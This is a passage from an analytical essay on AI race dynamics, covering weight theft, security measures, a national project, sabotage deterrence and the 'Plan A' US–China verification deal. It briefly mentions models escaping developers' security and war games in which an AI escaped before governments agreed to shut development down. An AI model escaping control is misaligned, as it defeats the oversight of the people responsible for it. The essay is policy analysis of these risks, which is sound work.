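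Gan's model suggests that the easier precautions aren't enough. In the model, raising the share of compute that every laboratory spends on safety research from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A common rule that slows all the laboratories down reduces it to about 4%. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but if speed is the main source of danger, the precautions that developers are most likely to keep after a theft are the less important ones.

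On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race, since each company still has as much to gain from speeding up.

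Fear of theft may strengthen some safety precautions, because the defences that keep spies out also make it harder for a model to escape. But security also slows a company down, by 10% in one of Aschenbrenner's examples, or more than five weeks a year. A company with a short lead might think it doesn't have time for both better security and a long pause.

### Whether secrecy shuts out outside testers

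Keeping secrets from spies could also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy, which conflicts with the openness required for public debate and accountability. Katzke and Futerman similarly object that a secret government project would probably develop superintelligence quickly and without public input, so even winning the race might leave enormous power with a few unaccountable people.

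Fear of theft doesn't have to stop outside testing. Testers can question a model inside a secure site without taking the weights away, and the developer can vet them as it does its own staff. Anthropic let METR study the company from the inside in 2026, but it removed so much of the evidence that the public can't check METR's reasoning.

Each tester with access to important secrets adds some risk. At Dean's rate of one spy per 200 people, a company that shares its secrets with 20 people has a 9.5% chance of employing at least one spy. If it adds five outside testers, the chance rises to 11.8%. This seems a fairly small increase in risk for an independent check, and many tests don't require access to the secrets at all. A company that shut out every tester and gave spies as the reason would probably have other reasons too.

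Secrecy may do more damage between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when each can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before the other responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest, but their teams choose a safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation. A laboratory that hides all its work from Chinese spies may also convince China that it is secretly racing.

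### Evidence from games and experiments

The closest thing to a direct test is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Thefts in the final turn changed the race immediately and often destabilised it. Some thefts led to further attacks, some led to negotiations, and some drew no response from any team.

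Companies in the game spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on safety near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

This is bad for safety, but it gives little support to the fifth premise. If even teams that had not lost their models refused to wait, theft can't be the main reason. The facilitators also found that technology companies almost always raced each other when all research was public and there was nothing to steal. That result seems to conflict with Gan's prediction that full openness would slow them down. Players may have raced because they could still hope to be first to take the last step.

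The evidence is also fairly weak, because it consists of the facilitators' own reflections, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Players know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die if they lose. A real chief executive might be more careful than they are, but having billions of dollars at stake might also make a chief executive less careful.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simpler race in pairs. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being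 the last.

Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. Players took more risks after their opponent had just done so. If developers behave the same way, a theft could reduce safety on both sides. The thief, still behind, would take risks to catch up, and the leader would then take more risks in response.

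The experiment is only suggestive, because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after both of their planned hypotheses had failed. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players also could not steal anything, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

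### Evidence from the companies

Developers have said publicly that they might change their safety standards in response to a rival's conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

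Neither clause mentions theft. A Chinese company running a stolen model with its safeguards removed would probably meet the condition, but so would a careless American competitor. The clauses are good evidence that developers expect to respond to rivals, but they don't provide any evidence that developers worry more about thieves than about each other.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect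 the leading companies.

Leaders of AI developers asked for a slower pace in the same month that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the developers' models, which suggests that fear of China does not simply make developers want to go faster. But a company can easily support a general slowdown while continuing at full speed itself. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm may keep going because it expects its rivals to press ahead if it slows down. This obstacle would remain even if every company's weights were perfectly secure.

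Gan's model shows that commercial competition could be enough to make AI companies rush, even without theft or a foreign rival. In the model, three companies competing for customers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. The model can't show that competition is the real cause, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed.

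None of this evidence separates fear of theft from ordinary competition. That would require comparing how long a developer tested its models, or how much compute it gave to alignment research, before and after it learned of a theft, while commercial competition stayed about the same. Without a publicly confirmed theft, nobody outside the companies can make that comparison. For now, the fifth premise is plausible for steps that cause long delays, such as a pause of several months, and fairly weak for routine testing. Commercial competition may already have ruled out long pauses, even without a theft.

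## What could reduce the pressure to race

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a country that has built an automated researcher but is still years from being able to protect it. The country can press ahead, in which case China steals the model and the two race through the intelligence explosion, or it can wait until its security is good enough and risk losing its lead.

How bad this choice is depends mostly on how early the country prepared. Suppose a leader that was six months ahead kept its model switched off for the 12 months that Dean expected the move from SL3 to SL5 to take. If its rival kept going, the leader would end up six months behind. A company that had prepared as the SL5 Task Force recommends could make the move in six months, which would leave the two countries level. Pressing ahead might preserve more of the lead than either, but both countries would then be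 racing with automated researchers. In one of the earlier examples, a leader that lost its model to a slow and poorly equipped thief was still five months ahead three months later.

Anything that eases this choice has to make theft less likely, make a stolen copy less useful, or make a lost lead less frightening.

### Why one company gains little from better security

Aschenbrenner gives the example of security measures that slow a company's research by 10%. Only that company is slowed, so it loses ground to its American competitors, while most of the benefit goes to the country. If every company accepted the delay, American research would run at 90% of its speed and the country would keep the resulting advantage. He thinks that is clearly better than running at full speed and keeping no advantage because China steals everything.

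The benefit also stays small until nearly everyone takes part, because a thief needs only one good model. Suppose a state tries to steal equally good automated researchers from three American companies. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success against a company with ordinary security and a 5% chance against a well-protected one.

| Companies with strong security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
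|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| One | 76% |
| Two | 55% |
| All three | 14% |

The first company to protect itself bears the full burden and lowers the country's risk by only about 11 percentage points. The last one lowers it by about 41 points but gains no more by doing so. A rule that binds all three companies removes this problem because none falls behind the others. They would still lose some ground to China, but much less than they would lose from a theft.

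Some companies keep valuable secrets without such a rule. Aschenbrenner mentions trading firms such as Jane Street, where an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out the firm's edge. But a trading firm's profits depend on keeping its secrets. An AI company may go on selling to American customers much as before even after China has copied its weights, so it has less reason to pay for protection.

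### What the government could add

Only a government has some of the powers needed to protect AI models from theft. Aschenbrenner lists intensive vetting of staff, the threat of prison for leaks, physical protection for data centres and the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. The Cipher Brief adds that American intelligence agencies may learn that foreign spies are after a particular company's research and can warn the company. It also warns that Chinese hackers could know more about unreleased American models than American officials do. It recommends that the president classify AI as critical infrastructure and put one agency in charge of helping developers.

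Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own list of state operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government, and a larger vetting programme would create more records of this kind.

Aschenbrenner expected that securing model weights would take years, because it requires new hardware and a different data centre design. He also argued that companies would lose less research time by starting early, because he thought the government would eventually demand extreme security anyway, and building it from scratch during an arms race would slow them far more.

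American policy has moved slowly in this direction. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI systems. It also asked defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) lists protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries among the order's aims, although much of the order concerns defending government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers.

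Trump's executive order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the NSA decides which models the government may evaluate before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give the government access to their models under a separate Commerce Department programme.

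For theft, the main weakness is that companies can opt out. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests they may feel they have little choice, because staying out could damage their reputation and invite scrutiny. But the order leaves the safeguards for model weights to be decided later, and a thief will prefer the company with the weakest ones. The threshold was also designed to measure hacking ability rather than the ability to do AI research. A model that could automate research would probably cross it anyway, since the two skills have improved together.

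The government can move faster than this when it is frightened. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to using export controls to stop a deployment of Claude. The administration feared that people could get around the model's safeguards. An actual theft might have a similar effect on security policy, but it would come too late to protect the stolen model.

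### A single national project

If the government merged the leading companies' work into one project, there would be fewer copies of the weights to protect, and the project would have no American competitor to fall behind. Pooling chips could also make a stolen copy less useful. In *AI 2027*, pooling all American chips would raise the leading company's two-to-one advantage over its Chinese rival to about seven to one.

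If speed is proportional to compute, a thief would fall behind that one company by a month every month, and behind a project with all the American chips by six months every month. The thief would fall behind more slowly if extra compute has diminishing returns. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. By that estimate, the thief would fall behind the single company by about 0.4 months every month and the national project by about 1.5. A government is unlikely to take every chip away from paying customers, so a real national project would gain less than this.

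A merger alone would not make the project secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that China could secretly tamper with components of the project's data centres to spy on it or sabotage it. Moving the supply chains for these components to the United States would take years, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. The paper also says that several foreign powers have probably penetrated the companies already. After a merger, a spy with access to one company's secrets might gain access to the secrets of all of them.

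The larger danger is that China could see the project as a threat. Katzke and Futerman argued that rivals who could not steal from such a project might attack it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a division to prepare responses to stolen weights, a rival's AGI and threats of military action, all of which the project might provoke. It also proposes a separate team to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI. That work would help only if it began when the project did, because China would have little reason to believe assurances of peaceful intent made after the chips were running.

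Kokotajlo also objects to the power a national project would create at home. He told Lawfare that even several leading companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", since the government could nationalise them. A national project improves security the most, but it makes everyone outside it more afraid of losing the lead.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, argued that a country behind in AI could sabotage the leader's project instead of trying to catch up. Data centres are large and vulnerable, so a state that thinks a rival is about to dominate it through AI could disrupt the rival's training runs with cyberattacks, or bomb the data centres if that failed.

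When both sides know this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. If they are right, losing the lead is less frightening, because the rival would not get to use it against the side that fell behind.

The threat works only if each side can tell when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a later proposal that includes a similar threat, contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other has such stations. The warning of an intelligence explosion would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Even people with access to much of Anthropic's own data disagreed for months in 2026 about whether its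 progress had doubled, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information.

Mistakes could therefore be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given month that a rival has started an intelligence explosion, and that warning signs appear 80% of the time if it has and 20% of the time if it hasn't. When the signs appear, the chance that the rival has started one is 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%. A state that attacked every time it saw the signs would usually be attacking ordinary research.

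The threat of sabotage probably wouldn't deter theft. The victim may never find out about the theft, and few governments would believe a threat to bomb data centres over a copied file. A more credible threat would be to attack the thief's data centres if it used the model to start an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion requires many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but the thief could keep backup copies of the weights and start again elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already isolated many of its data centres from outside networks.

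Good security also makes this kind of deterrence less stable. An isolated network keeps out saboteurs as well as spies, so a rival might have no option short of a missile strike. It also stops the rival from seeing what the developer is doing, which makes false alarms more likely. A country that protected its weights perfectly could look more dangerous, unless it found another way to show what it was using them for.

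### A deal to slow down

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described an agreement under which the United States and China would show each other their AI research. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement is Plan A, one of five options that Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2040* (Axios, *First look*, 2026), discussed on Lawfare.

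| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety, but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and holds China back too, with strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down AI development |

Plan C uses up part of the American lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months, so a theft could make it impossible.

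Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the agreement would work. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply. They would then trace existing chips by checking sales records and searching for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of these chips. Nearly all chips, old and new, would go into data centres that both sides could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo says the governments could begin without it by sending people to check that the machines were off, though that would be expensive. In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the governments set up the system.

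Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. These centres would have slow connections between their chips, making them very inefficient for training. In the research centres, companies would have to publish their training methods, model designs and a running log of their work. They could keep improving their models up to a limit that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

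Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods, which would leave spies much less to steal. Kokotajlo already assumes that Chinese intelligence gets most of these methods. The companies would still keep their weights secret, partly so that terrorists couldn't remove the safeguards. Limits on outgoing data would make copying a model over the network take decades, and a thief who got the weights some other way would have few unmonitored chips to run them on. Losing a lead would also matter less, because a rival six months ahead could not use that time to start an intelligence explosion. In the race model, making a lost lead matter less has an effect similar to lowering enmity.

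### Whether either side could break out

Aschenbrenner thought such an agreement was fanciful. He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also believe that falling a few months behind could mean losing permanently. Either side could break out of it by starting an intelligence explosion, and each would expect the other to do so.

Kokotajlo says that worry about secret projects was one of the main reasons for Plan A's design. His team worked through a case in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and calculated that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading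 companies had before the deal. The commenter gave the project about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than the top human experts before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

Kokotajlo's more general reply to people who fear secret projects is that if a small one could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could probably get there in a few months. Anyone who believes a small project could do this should be even more worried about the present race. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold.

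A secret project would be more dangerous if it started with stolen weights. Kokotajlo thinks it might take about a year to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, though he is very unsure. By his rule for compute, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would work about a fifth as fast, so it would need about five years. A thief who copied an expert-level model in 2035 could then reach superintelligence in 2040, the same year as the countries that kept to the deal. This rough calculation suggests that weight security would matter at least as much under Plan A as it does now, because theft would be the fastest way to cheat. Kokotajlo also expects a secret project to get much of its progress from the open projects, so he wants the open projects to go slowly enough that they don't speed up the secret one too much. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different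 intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

Breaking out openly would be much faster, because the world would have built many more chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks the world could have 100 times as much compute after several years, a build-up that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". By Kokotajlo's rule, research would then be ten times as fast, so a transition that would have taken a year would take about five weeks.

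Plan A proposes letting each government destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its data centres where the other could easily reach them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly the amount of compute they had before the deal.

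Davidson doubts that governments would go through with destroying a rival's data centres, because they would expect to lose their own, and by then much of their economies would depend on them. Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He accepts that if one country broke out and the others were only moderately worried, they might let it continue. He would still prefer that to the present situation, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety.

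Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let software improve, so that a broken deal would leave less compute to race with. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but says that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. Better software also makes small secret projects more capable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement described a case where only the American and Chinese governments know of an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run superintelligent systems without the other noticing, and inspections would be of little use whichever version of the plan the governments had chosen.

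### Whether both governments would agree

Plan A has no set way of settling disputes. In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while people use it, and American regulators consider this dangerous. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements exist to replace this sort of contest with rules, and that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without such rules. China might use its power to destroy chips for an unrelated reason, if it thought the American economy would suffer more. Kokotajlo replied that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present race, and invited critics to propose something better.

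Another objection in the critique is that China may not feel it needs a deal. China makes more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will be decisive. This objection is fairly strong, because the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching superintelligence first. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that China might accept a deal only if it made China America's equal, while the United States might insist on staying ahead. Kokotajlo thinks China will become more interested once it realises that it isn't going to catch up. A theft could delay that, because having the leading US model would give China more reason to think it can win.

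The project's own estimates of the chance of something like Plan A are low. 80,000 Hours puts it at 5–20% in its interview with Kokotajlo, and Friedman cites individual estimates of 3–15% in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman also objects that a scenario meant to test a policy shouldn't assume the political change that the policy requires. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as evidence that governments would agree, but it is less relevant to whether they should.

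The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, most of them starting a few months before AI automates AI research. Players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped or something similar. About ten games started with both governments already interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, though roughly two still ended in disaster after a new administration removed the limits. People who choose to play these games can easily imagine a late agreement, though others may not.

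Smuggled chips are a more practical obstacle to a deal. Even if the Chinese government wants one, it can't prove that it isn't hiding chips if it doesn't know where they all are. Kokotajlo would either enforce the chip controls properly or repeal them.

### What one country could do first

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices itself. He suggests, among other things, making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects China to catch up only a little, because so much of its progress depends on American progress.

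If he is right, waiting for better security hurts the leader less than Aschenbrenner feared, at least until the rival steals a model that can automate AI research. A leader that plans to wait should therefore do so before it builds such a model.

The United States could also start building the tools for a deal without deciding whether it wants one. The Institute for Progress recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, work with companies on verification technology and help build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that don't need another country's cooperation. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of Plan A's first verification hardware at less than $10 billion, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. The equipment would take a year or two to develop,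 so governments would have to start now to have it ready for an automated researcher in 2027 or 2028.
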